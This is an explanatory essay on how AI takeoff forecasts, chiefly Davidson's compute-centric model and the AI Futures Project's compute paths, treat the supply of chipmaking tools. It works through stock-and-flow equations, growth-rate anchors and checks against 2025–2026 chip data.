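# What AI takeoff models assume about the growth of chipmaking equipment supply

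## How chip tools limit the growth of computing power

AI takeoff models are mathematical forecasts of how fast AI capabilities and the economy will grow during "takeoff", the period that begins when AI systems start to do a large part of human work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Takeoff models estimate the length of that interval and show what it depends on.

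Most of these models treat computing power, or "compute", as the main input to AI. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They count better algorithms as if they were extra operations, and call the adjusted figure "effective compute". Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them. He then estimates how quickly the world will close that gap, which depends on better algorithms, better chips and more spending on chips. But more spending produces more compute only if factories can make the chips, and the factories need highly specialised machines from a handful of suppliers. Every takeoff model therefore assumes something about how fast the supply of those machines can grow, even if the modeller never mentions them.

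### From toolmaker to computing power

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon, in factories called fabs. The machines in a fab are called tools, or semiconductor equipment. Lithography tools print the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest patterns on advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Deposition tools coat the wafer with ultra-thin layers of material, etching tools engrave the printed pattern into the wafer, and cleaning tools strip off the remaining coating. Planarization tools flatten the surface dozens of times for each wafer, and inspection and measurement tools find defects. Finally, packaging tools join the chip to its memory and its connections, and test tools check that it works. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, lists several more categories, such as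 ion-implant and thermal-processing machines.

Few firms make these tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the Dutch share of the 2024 lithography market at 79%, and the American share at 61% in deposition, 60% in planarization and 59% in dry etching. DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?* names Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as the leaders in deposition and etching, and KLA in inspection. A fab needs every kind of tool, so spare etching machines are no use to a fab that cannot get lithography machines.

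Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It combines each processor with high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which need their own chipmaking tools. Once installed in data centres, the chips add to the compute stock, the total computing capacity in use at a given time. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

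TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, reports that TSMC was still installing tools there that month and planned volume production for the third quarter of 2027.

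Chipmaking tools are not always the main limit on chip production. During the Covid-era chip boom, ASML could meet only about half of the demand for its machines, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML then prepared extra capacity, and its chief executive vowed in April 2026 that it would not become the bottleneck again. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the scarcest input in late 2025. Chipmakers' caution also slows expansion, because they remember earlier booms that ended badly.

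TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion plans. This is weaker evidence than it seems that tool supply won't limit growth, because TSMC prepares its capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance, so the plans presumably already fit what the suppliers can deliver. A takeoff could bring orders far beyond any such plan, and the pace of expansion would then depend on how fast toolmakers could enlarge their own factories.

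### Two rounds of accumulation

Tools work for years, and so do chips. Growth in computing power is therefore a matter of two stocks, one of which feeds the other. In the simplest form, with time in years:

Installed base: K(t+1) = (1 − d) × K(t) + M(t)

Chip output: Y(t) = q(t) × K(t)

Compute stock: C(t+1) = (1 − r) × C(t) + s(t) × h(t) × Y(t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- K(t) is the installed base, the number of tools at work in fabs in year t.
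- M(t) is tool output, the number of new tools that toolmakers deliver during the year.
- d is the fraction of tools that fabs retire each year.
- Y(t) is chip output, the number of chips that fabs make in the year.
- q(t) is the number of chips that fabs get from each tool in a year.
- C(t) is the stock of AI compute.
- r is the fraction of that stock that drops out each year, as chips fail or become obsolete.
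- s(t) is the share of chip output that goes to AI.
- h(t) is the computing capacity of one AI chip.

A single K is a simplification. With many kinds of tool, the scarcest kind sets chip output.

Dividing the first equation by K(t) gives the growth rate of the installed base, M(t)/K(t) − d. This rate depends on tool output relative to the tools already in place, so the base can grow even when tool output is flat. Suppose that fabs have 100 tools, toolmakers deliver 20 a year, and no tool retires. After five years fabs have 200 tools and, with q unchanged, chip output has doubled. The annual growth rate falls from 20% in the first year to 11% in the fifth. If fabs retire tools, growth stops once retirements equal deliveries, which happens when K reaches M/d.

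By the same arithmetic, faster tool production takes years to add much compute. The example can be extended by assuming that each tool yields one unit of compute a year, the compute stock starts at 300 units and there are no losses. With 20 new tools a year, the stock reaches 1,000 units after five years. If toolmakers instead double their output to 40 a year at the start and hold it there, the stock is 540 units instead of 520 after two years, a gain of 4%, and 1,200 instead of 1,000 after five years, a gain of 20%. The gains come slowly because the additional tools have to build up in the fabs first, and then the additional chips have to build up in the data centres. The example also assumes that a tool reaches full output the year after delivery, which is quick by TSMC's account of how long a new fab takes to ramp up.

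Flat tool output cannot sustain growth forever, though. For the installed base to keep growing by 25% a year, M(t)/K(t) must stay constant, so tool output must also grow by 25% a year. A modeller who assumes steady growth in the number of chips, with no change in chips per tool, is in effect assuming the same growth in the number of tools.

Hardware losses further increase the number of new chips needed for growth. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, the compute stock follows an equation much like the third one above. *GATE* cites estimates that computing hardware loses around 30% of its capacity a year. At that rate, the world has to add new chips equal to nearly a third of the stock each year just to keep it from shrinking.

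### Three sources of extra AI compute

More AI compute can come from adding tools (a higher M), getting more or better chips from the same tools (a higher q or h), or moving existing capacity to AI (a higher s). The three differ a good deal in how soon they work and how much compute they can add.

Building more tools is the slow route, but it is the only one that adds to the stock of tools on which the other two depend. TSMC's recent expansion illustrates the delay. In April 2026 the company expected to invest close to $56 billion during the year, and by July it had raised its forecast to $60–64 billion. In April it also announced three additional fabs for its 3-nanometre process, which is used to make many current AI chips, but the first was due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the last in 2028. Wei expected supply to stay very tight in the meantime.

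Existing tools can produce more computing power in several ways. TSMC is converting tools from its older 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and is trying to get more wafers from its existing fabs. Chip designers also improve performance per chip, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Some of that growth came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, as common AI formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and little of that gain is left. Some can also come from making chips larger, which raises h but lowers q, because fewer chips fit on a wafer.

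A better chip design also takes effect more slowly than a better algorithm, because it improves only the chips that fabs have yet to make, while a better algorithm helps on every chip already running. *GATE* builds this difference into its equations, so even a sudden jump in chip quality raises the model's compute stock gradually.

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to take capacity from phones and PCs. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66% in the second, while smartphones fell from 26% to 22%. Revenue shares depend on prices as well as volumes, but production figures show the same shift. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre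 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The firm also calculates that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers on that process to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors.

Shifting capacity from other products to AI can add only a limited amount of growth, however. Going from 60% to 86% multiplies AI's portion of a given output by a little over 1.4, and going to 100% would multiply it by less than 1.7. After that, AI compute from those lines can grow only through more tools or better use of them. Recent growth is therefore a doubtful guide to later growth. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown roughly 2.5-fold a year. If performance per chip kept to its long-run trend of 1.6-fold a year, the remaining factor, also about 1.6, came from larger numbers of AI chips. A modeller who projects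 that factor forward should know how much of it came from capacity that used to serve other products, because that part cannot continue indefinitely.

### Four ways to represent supply

The simplest way to model this is with a fixed growth rate. Economists call such a rate exogenous, meaning that the modeller sets it and nothing in the model changes it. Davidson guesses that world spending on compute would double about every three years once major actors had grasped AI's economic potential, a growth rate of about 22% a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from the AI Futures Project, projects that the stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, through more efficient chips and higher production. A fixed rate is easy to state and to vary, but it does not respond to prices, so it would stay the same even if buyers offered toolmakers ten times as much.

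Davidson's growth rates are all instantaneous, or continuously compounded, so a quantity growing at rate g is e^g times as large after one year. An instantaneous rate of 22% is therefore about 25% a year, since e^0.22 is about 1.25. Over ten years, that rate multiplies chip spending by about 9, whereas misreading the 22% as an annual rate would give 7.3.

A second approach is to make the growth of supply endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it from what people will pay for expansion. In *GATE*, each unit of new compute costs more the faster the stock expands. Economists call the extra an adjustment cost, and in the paper's preferred settings it rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment. Supply responds to demand, as it does in real markets, but the tools never run out, so an investor with enough money can always expand faster.

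Forecasters can also estimate chip output by multiplying the number of EUV tools in place by the wafers each tool processes a year and the chips each wafer yields. This estimate starts from ASML's published output, and anyone can check its first few years against the company's stated plans. Beyond those plans, forecasters still have to choose a growth rate for tool output.

The last option is a feedback loop, in which AI raises the supply of the chips it runs on. AI systems might take over engineering and planning work at toolmakers and fabs, which would raise M or q. The resulting chips would run more AI, and growth could then speed up without any further outside input. Modellers can combine this loop with the other methods. Davidson does so in part by having AI speed up research into better chips and raise economic growth, which adds to spending on compute. The strength of the loop for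 the tools themselves depends on how much of the work is physical, such as assembling a lithography machine or running test wafers through a new line, and on whether AI can shorten that physical work too.

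## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: chip production grows at a fixed rate

The Full Takeoff Model is the economic simulation behind Davidson's 2023 study, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can adjust the parameters and see how the results change.

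The model advances in steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the world's largest AI training run, and from that figure it works out how many cognitive tasks AI can do. Automation then speeds up research and economic growth, which makes the next training run larger. Four factors determine the size of the run, and the first three concern hardware:

Effective compute in the largest run = chips in the world × share of those chips in the run × FLOP per chip × software quality

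Because Davidson uses instantaneous growth rates, the rates of the four factors simply add up.

### Dollars as a stand-in for chips

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the 2023 study, Davidson calls the number of chips "$ on FLOP globally" and the performance of each chip "FLOP/$". These labels make sense only given his view of what happens after wake-up, when major actors grasp AI's economic value and start investing as fast as they can. He expects buyers to have more money than chipmakers can absorb. His example is a buyer who wants $100 billion of AI chips when Nvidia's data-centre business, a large part of the market, takes in about $10 billion a year. Such a buyer would mostly push up prices. Davidson therefore excludes price rises by treating the price of a chip as constant, and asks only how fast the world can make more chips.

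Under this simplification, all increases in spending go toward more chips, and all increases in FLOP/$ come from better ones. In practice, a new fab often provides both more chips and better ones, since it makes a different kind of chip from the old fab. Davidson suspects he has attributed too much past growth to larger numbers of chips. He guesses that the error has little effect on the results, but says this part of the framework feels conceptually confused.

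Each year's production then adds to a stock:

FLOP capacity next year = FLOP capacity this year + world output × fraction of output spent on FLOP × FLOP/$

This equation has the same form as the general equation for the compute stock, but without a term for chips that fail or become obsolete. It also doesn't distinguish AI chips from other chips, which Davidson lists as a weakness. It uses one number, the growth rate of spending on FLOP, in place of the installed base of tools and the yearly output of toolmakers.

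### Where the 22% comes from

Davidson based his guess of 22% after wake-up on past cases in which an industry expanded under heavy demand. He drew a range from each case and averaged the midpoints of the three he found most useful.

| Anchor | Growth rates Davidson found | Range he drew | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | 25% |
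| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The average is 21.7%. Davidson gave less weight to the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry, which grew at 6% from 2012 to 2020 and at 18% from 2018 to 2020, because weak demand may have held it back. Including his 5–20% range for revenue growth would lower the average only to about 19%, so the choice of anchors matters little compared with whether any of them resembles a rush to build chip factories.

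TSMC's revenue growth is a reasonable basis for the estimate in one respect, because a single firm can take customers from rivals and so shows how fast a chipmaker can grow when demand is not the limit. But the whole industry cannot take customers, engineers or tool orders from itself, so it may not be able to match one firm's growth rate. Revenue can also grow through higher prices rather than higher volume. In response, Davidson notes that TSMC's capital spending was growing at about 35%, which suggests real expansion. However, the number of employees grew at only 8%, and he doubts that output could keep growing at 30% with so few new staff.

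The munitions figures come from countries that had a very strong reason to expand production. American output grew at rates as high as 80%, though from a small base. Much of this growth came from refitting existing factories. Davidson lowers his range because nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make cutting-edge chips. This adjustment is a judgement call, since the wartime record includes no industry with a supply chain as complicated as that of chips.

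For the fab anchor, Davidson also assumes that the number of fabs could double in the time it takes to build one, which is two to five years, as if each existing fab trained the staff for one new fab. He calls this aggressive. However, construction time alone does not determine the growth rate, because builders could start many fabs at once if they had the tools and engineers, or only a few if they did not. Assuming that the number of fabs doubles in three years implies that toolmakers could deliver as many tools in that time as all existing fabs contain.

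None of the three anchors measures toolmakers, but the formula for the installed base's growth shows how much they would have to expand. Suppose the base has been growing at 6% a year, no tools retire and chips per tool stay the same. To lift growth to 22% at wake-up, toolmakers would have to raise output almost fourfold at once (22 divided by 6 is 3.7), then by 22% a year. If fabs retire 5% of their tools a year, the initial jump is about 2.5-fold. Higher output per tool would reduce it further. But Davidson's growth rate changes immediately at wake-up, so the model has no period in which toolmakers enlarge their own factories.

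Davidson describes the estimates in this part of the study as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and says that the speed of chip expansion deserves far more attention than he gave it. He would be surprised by a growth rate below 10% or above 40%. Over five years, 10% multiplies chip production by 1.6, 22% by 3 and 40% by 7.4. The growth continues until the world spends about 10% of its output on FLOP, but in most simulations AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

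### Growth from a rising share of existing chips

The largest training run can grow much faster than chip production because at first it uses only a small share of the world's chips. Davidson estimates that spending on the largest run grows at 97% just after wake-up, with 22% from more chips and 75% from using a larger share of them. Once the share reaches its limit, spending grows at only 22%.

The limit depends on how much computing capacity exists. Drew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, estimated for Davidson that the world's discrete graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year of non-stop use. Including the slower processors in phones and other devices raised the figure to about 2 × 10^29. Davidson takes 10% as a realistic ceiling for one training run, for example 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest public run in July 2022 had used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP,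 so the share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude. He expected ordinary growth in training budgets to leave one or two orders of magnitude by 2030.

Suppose that at wake-up the largest run's share of chips can still rise tenfold. At 75% growth, that takes about three years. The number of chips about doubles in that time, so the hardware in the largest run grows roughly 20-fold, and newly expanded production accounts for only a factor of two. Over the next three years, the number of chips doubles again but the share stays constant, so the hardware in the largest run only doubles.

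Davidson gives two speeds for the rising share. His discussion of the engineering problems leads to a tenfold increase about every two years, or threefold a year, which is a growth rate of 110%. His totals use 75%, or about 2.1-fold a year. Open Philanthropy's summary combines the two as "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", although a quantity growing at 72% only doubles in a year.

The results of Davidson's simplest calculation, a toy model without AI automation, fit the lower figure. Effective compute in the largest run grows in this model by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the share has stopped rising. The difference of 0.3 corresponds to a growth rate of 69%, which is close to 72% or 75% and well short of 110%. The evidence is less clear for the full simulation, because the summary's description of how it works gives the threefold figure. A tenfold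 rise in the share takes 3.1 years at 75% and 2.1 years at 110%.

Either way, a takeoff barely depends on toolmakers if it starts when AI training uses only a small share of the world's chips. Davidson imagines one large buyer acquiring most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and making its training run 100 times larger than any before. Tool supply would not slow this down, because the chips would come from existing fabs. He also concludes that if AI companies enlarge their training runs while AI is still weak, they use up the remaining share before takeoff and remove one cause of a very fast takeoff.

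### Better chips, and the delay before they arrive

Davidson models the effect of hardware research on FLOP/$ separately. He uses a rule from growth economics, in which each doubling of cumulative research spending produces a fixed number of doublings of FLOP/$. He estimates that number by dividing the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative spending. From 2006 to 2022, the FLOP/$ of graphics processors grew 28% a year and cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew 5.4% a year, which gives 5.2 doublings. The same method gives 6.7 for 1970 to 2018. He also assumes that the returns shrink as chips approach physical limits.

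Davidson expects research spending to grow 17% a year after wake-up. He bases this partly on ASML, the largest toolmaker in lithography, whose research budget grew at that rate from 2016 to 2021. He uses ASML only as an example of how fast a company can expand research, and does not take its production of machines into account.

If cumulative spending also grew at 17%, FLOP/$ would grow at 88% and double about every nine months. But cumulative spending includes decades of past research, so its growth rate changes slowly. If growth in yearly spending jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total rises from 5% to about 7% after three years and just over 10% after eight. At the three-year point, FLOP/$ would be growing at about 36%. A short takeoff leaves little time for human research spending to improve chips, so most of the acceleration in hardware has to come from AI doing the research.

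The model also includes a delay between a chip's design and its commercial release, called "Hardware adoption delay" in the web interface. The best guess is one year. The low value of zero is for new designs that fabs can make on existing production lines, and the high value of 2.5 years is for designs that need a new fab.

In an online discussion of the study, a reader asked Davidson whether the delay could be much longer if chip performance improved very quickly, since a new fab might need new kinds of machine and toolmakers might first have to build factories to make them. Davidson agreed. He said the one-year figure was an average over improvements that do and do not need a new fab, and he accepted that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. The reader also asked whether the model had a separate delay for mass-producing the new chips. It does not, but the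 stock equation has a similar effect, because new chips take months or years to become a large part of the world's computing capacity.

A delay matters more when research is moving faster. When FLOP/$ doubles every three years, a one-year delay leaves it about 20% lower than it would have been. If it doubled every four months, the same delay would leave it at one-eighth of that level. Tool factories could therefore become a serious obstacle once AI has made chip design fast.

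A longer delay only partly captures the effect of a shortage of tool factories, though. A shortage would affect both when better chips arrive and how many chips are made, but the delay parameter changes only the first. The number of chips would still grow at 22% even if the delay were five years.

### How AI automation affects chip production

The 22% growth rate holds only while the world economy grows at its ordinary 3%. In the simulation, the fraction of world output spent on FLOP grows at about 19% after wake-up, and economic growth adds the other 3 percentage points. When AI raises economic growth, it raises the growth of chip production by the same number of percentage points. If world output grows at 5%, chip production grows at 24%.

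The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. Chipmaking has no function of its own, so AI can speed it up only by making the whole economy larger. Davidson calls this conservative, since a world short of chips would surely use AI to build fabs and get more chips out of them. He modelled AI's effect on chip production directly in later work.

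In a simplified version of the model, if effective compute grows at about 100%, AI adds roughly half a percentage point to economic growth for every percent of cognitive tasks it has automated. Through this indirect link, AI's contribution to chip production passes the 22% from human investment when AI does about 45% of tasks. In hardware and software research, AI overtakes human investment at about 25%. Allowing for bottlenecks raises all these thresholds somewhat.

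The indirect link becomes very strong towards the end of takeoff. Open Philanthropy's summary gives the median doubling time of world output at several points before AI could automate all cognitive tasks. Converting these times to growth rates and adding 19% gives a rough idea of how fast chip production would be growing:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of world output | Growth rate of world output | Implied growth rate of chip production |
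|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 29% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 99% | 118% |

The last column assumes that wake-up has already happened and that spending on FLOP has not reached its cap. Davidson acknowledges that the output figures are too high because the model lets companies put new AI to work without delay, and this column has the same flaw. Even so, chip production two years before full automation would be growing faster than the 40% that he thought surprising. He chose that limit for a world with little help from AI, so the two figures do not contradict each other. But growth at either rate requires the same physical work. At 118%, chip production would double in about seven months, far less time than it takes to build a fab or a factory for lithography machines.

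Limited physical capital slows economic growth in the model. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines and equipment could raise world output only about sixfold. But the model treats all equipment as a single stock, so it cannot represent a shortage of chipmaking tools when other equipment is plentiful. Expanding compute faster also carries no extra cost in Davidson's model, whereas it does in *GATE*.

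### How long takeoff lasts, and what changes the answer

Davidson's toy model, which includes human investment but no AI automation, gives a takeoff of about eight years for a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute. The full simulation adds several bottlenecks and gives a takeoff of about 12 years without automation. Automation shortens this to about five years, which is his main result.

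Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in 10% of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. The online description, which reflects another version of the model, gives a median of 3.6 years. Takeoff is typically faster in the randomised runs than in the five-year case, mainly because the typical gap is smaller and because the runs include the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

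Davidson tested which parameters matter most by moving each one from a cautious to an aggressive value and leaving the rest unchanged. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the public code, ranks them by how much they change the length of takeoff. The top two are the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and the gap between that and the compute needed for AI that can do a fifth of those tasks. The other five on Davidson's list concern matters such as the returns to software research and the ease of automating research. The list does not include the growth of chip production or the hardware delay.

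The toy model helps explain why. In it, a rising share of chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude, and everything else covers the remaining three at about 0.4 a year, which takes 7.5 years. Growth in chip production contributes less than a quarter of that rate. If chip production grows by 10% a year, the time rises to 8.6 years, and at 40% it falls to 6.3. Even if chip production stopped growing, the time would rise only to about ten years. Most of the growth comes from better software and better chips, and Davidson assumes that both keep improving regardless of the number of chips.

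The result is more sensitive to chip growth when the gap is larger. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson's plausible range, and the share still covers only one, the difference between 10% and 40% chip growth is about five and a half years, compared with a little over two for the smaller gap. Testing one parameter at a time around the best guess cannot reveal such interactions.

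The test also treats chip growth as independent of hardware research, although both depend on chipmaking tools. Much of the historical gain in FLOP/$ came from finer manufacturing processes, which needed new machines. If toolmakers could not deliver those machines, both the quality and the number of chips would suffer, and the effect on takeoff would be larger than that of changing either parameter alone.

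### Objections to the treatment of hardware

The most detailed criticism comes from an unnamed reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer calls the study close to the best that this kind of analysis can achieve, but objects to the way it combines hardware and software. Davidson multiplies them, which implies that a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer argues that better algorithms gain more from large amounts of compute, and cites measurements showing that the advantage of the transformer, the neural network design most current AI systems use, over an older design called the LSTM grew with the compute used. If this trend continued from training runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs of 10^36, a single improvement of this kind would be worth about 150 times more than Davidson's method implies.

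If the reviewer is right, physical compute is more valuable than the model suggests, because each additional chip also raises the return on better software. Slow growth in tool supply would then hold back AI progress more. But the extrapolation covers 12 orders of magnitude and is based on one comparison between designs, so the factor of 150 is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

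The reviewer also objects that growth can keep accelerating only if the time between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer applies this to software and asks Davidson either to defend the assumption or to model the delays. The point is stronger for hardware, where a new design is useless until a fab has made it. Davidson partly answers this in his summary, where he expects short delays in chip production because the industry doesn't deal with the public and so faces less regulation and less resistance from distrustful customers. He also lengthens his final estimates by about 30% to allow for various frictions. His argument for short delays covers companies' willingness to adopt AI, but not the time physically needed to build and install machines, which regulation hardly affects.

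A reader's comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an online post about the study, notes that buying most of TSMC's yearly output might be enough to train one highly capable system, but replacing human workers takes a certain amount of silicon for each of them. Under Davidson's best guesses, this is a minor problem. In his central case, training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes so much compute that the same hardware could afterwards run around 10 trillion copies. The problem becomes serious if training turns out to take little compute. AI could then be capable of every task long before the world had enough chips to run it widely, and the growth of chip production would have a much greater effect on the length of takeoff.

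The reviewer also complains that nobody has tested the model against events, and suggests looking for predictions that observers could check by about 2027.

### The 22% against growth in 2025–2026

The growth of AI hardware since 2024 is one such check, but an imperfect one. Davidson's 22% applies only after wake-up, which he places at the point when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. It is hard to measure whether AI has reached that point, but the chip spending of 2025 and 2026 resembles the rush he had in mind.

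Davidson's rate looks far too low at first sight. Epoch AI found that newly added AI compute doubles about every nine months, which is an instantaneous growth rate of about 92% a year. If performance per chip has kept to its long-run trend, growth in the number of AI chips accounts for about 45 percentage points of this, which is twice Davidson's best guess and above the top of his range.

But the 22% refers to all chips, and much of the recent growth in AI chips has come from capacity previously used for other products. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output to rise enough between 2026 and 2027 to increase AI production on those lines by about 36%, even with no additional wafers. Subtracting that 36% from 45% leaves about 9 percentage points for new tools and better use of old ones. This split is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different periods and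 TSMC also makes AI chips on other processes. It suggests that underlying capacity has grown at a rate closer to the bottom of Davidson's range than to the top.

In 2023 the market for AI chips was growing at about 30%. Davidson did not base his model's growth rate on that figure because he thought the growth probably came from AI chips displacing other chips.

The share of AI compute that goes into the largest training runs has probably also been rising. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, a rate of 139%. AI compute as a whole grew at 92%, so a rising share would account for the other 47 points, though again the periods differ. At that pace the share increases tenfold in about five years. The more AI companies raise this share before takeoff begins, the sooner their largest training runs will depend on how fast the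 world can make additional chips.

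## The AI Futures Project's forecasts: compute follows a set path

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, decides in advance how much computing power there will be each year. Nothing that happens in its simulation can change those amounts, whereas in Davidson's model faster economic growth speeds up chip production. The group's forecasters model in detail how AI speeds up software research.

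The AI Futures Project has published two set paths for compute. The first, from April 2025, covers the world's AI compute to the end of 2027. The second, part of the AI Futures Model of December 2025, covers the leading AI developer's compute into the 2050s.

### Tenfold growth by the end of 2027

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. It projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million units in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The stock grows 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and more chips a factor of 1.65.

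Dean counts chips by their area. He expected Nvidia's Rubin processor to be six times as fast as the H100 but 2.4 times as large, so he attributes only a 2.5-fold gain, the increase in speed per unit of area, to better chips. Counting by area suits a study of chipmaking tools because a fab's output is an area of finished silicon.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
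| Area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Compute stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The leading developer's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or 40-fold in the three years from the end of 2024. A factor of about ten comes from growth in the world's stock of compute, and a factor of about four from growth in the developer's share of that stock, which Dean expected to rise from about 5% to 15–20%.

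AI has almost no effect on these figures, even though AI automates research during 2027 in the scenario. Dean assumes that automated chip design will raise the average 2027 chip's performance to 2.4 times that of the H100, instead of the 2.2 times he would otherwise expect.

### Wafers, packaging and memory, but no tools

Dean examined three stages of production and concluded that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit how fast production could grow. Capacity in both had grown about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and the main suppliers were planning for about 1.6-fold growth a year afterwards. He expected them to double capacity each year, then reduced this to 1.65-fold because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

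He thought wafers were plentiful. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, without counting TSMC's expansion of about 15% a year. After 2027 he expected wafers to run short and slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

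The forecast doesn't mention lithography machines or other chipmaking tools, but it implies a growth rate for them. If the output of each tool stays the same, expanding wafer capacity by 15% a year requires 15% more tools each year. At that rate, capacity grows 1.75-fold from 2023 to 2027, while the area of AI chips in Dean's table grows more than eightfold. The remaining factor of nearly five has to come from wafers previously used for other products.

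Dean's rate for the years after 2027 is 25% a year, about the same as Davidson's 22%, which is an instantaneous rate and compounds to about 25% a year. Wafer capacity expands by only 15% a year, so either fabs have to expand faster or AI's share of wafers has to keep rising. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, and from that level a rising share could make up the difference for less than two years, though it could do so for many years if AI started from a small share.

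### The 2025 forecast against events

Compute has grown faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled in 2025, compared with 2.1-fold growth in Dean's table, and that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, compared with his 2.2-fold. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Dean's table has the stock growing 2.2-fold in 2026. That Epoch AI figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic and may not match Dean's unit exactly.

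The forecast of how concentrated compute would become also looks about right. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI internally forecasts a data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and Dean had projected about 10 gigawatts for the leading developer.

Dean's wafer forecast was less accurate. He considered a shortage very unlikely before 2028, but by April 2026 TSMC already expected supply to stay very tight until its new fabs opened. Fast growth in AI compute is therefore poor evidence that tool supply has grown faster than he assumed.

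The scenario has been less accurate about what compute achieves than about how fast compute grows. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) rated compute growth as mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest training run, but put overall quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later raised the overall figure to 70–90%.

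### When growth slows, and why

The AI Futures Project introduced its current model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model estimates when AI will reach two milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding. The second is superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff in this model is the time between the two, so it starts later than Davidson's takeoff and ends at a higher level of ability.

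In the model, developers use compute to train AI, to run the AI systems that write code, and to run experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, built a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with eight parameters instead of 33. His paper *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The yearly growth factor then falls linearly from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, which approximates the AI Futures Project's path after 2030.

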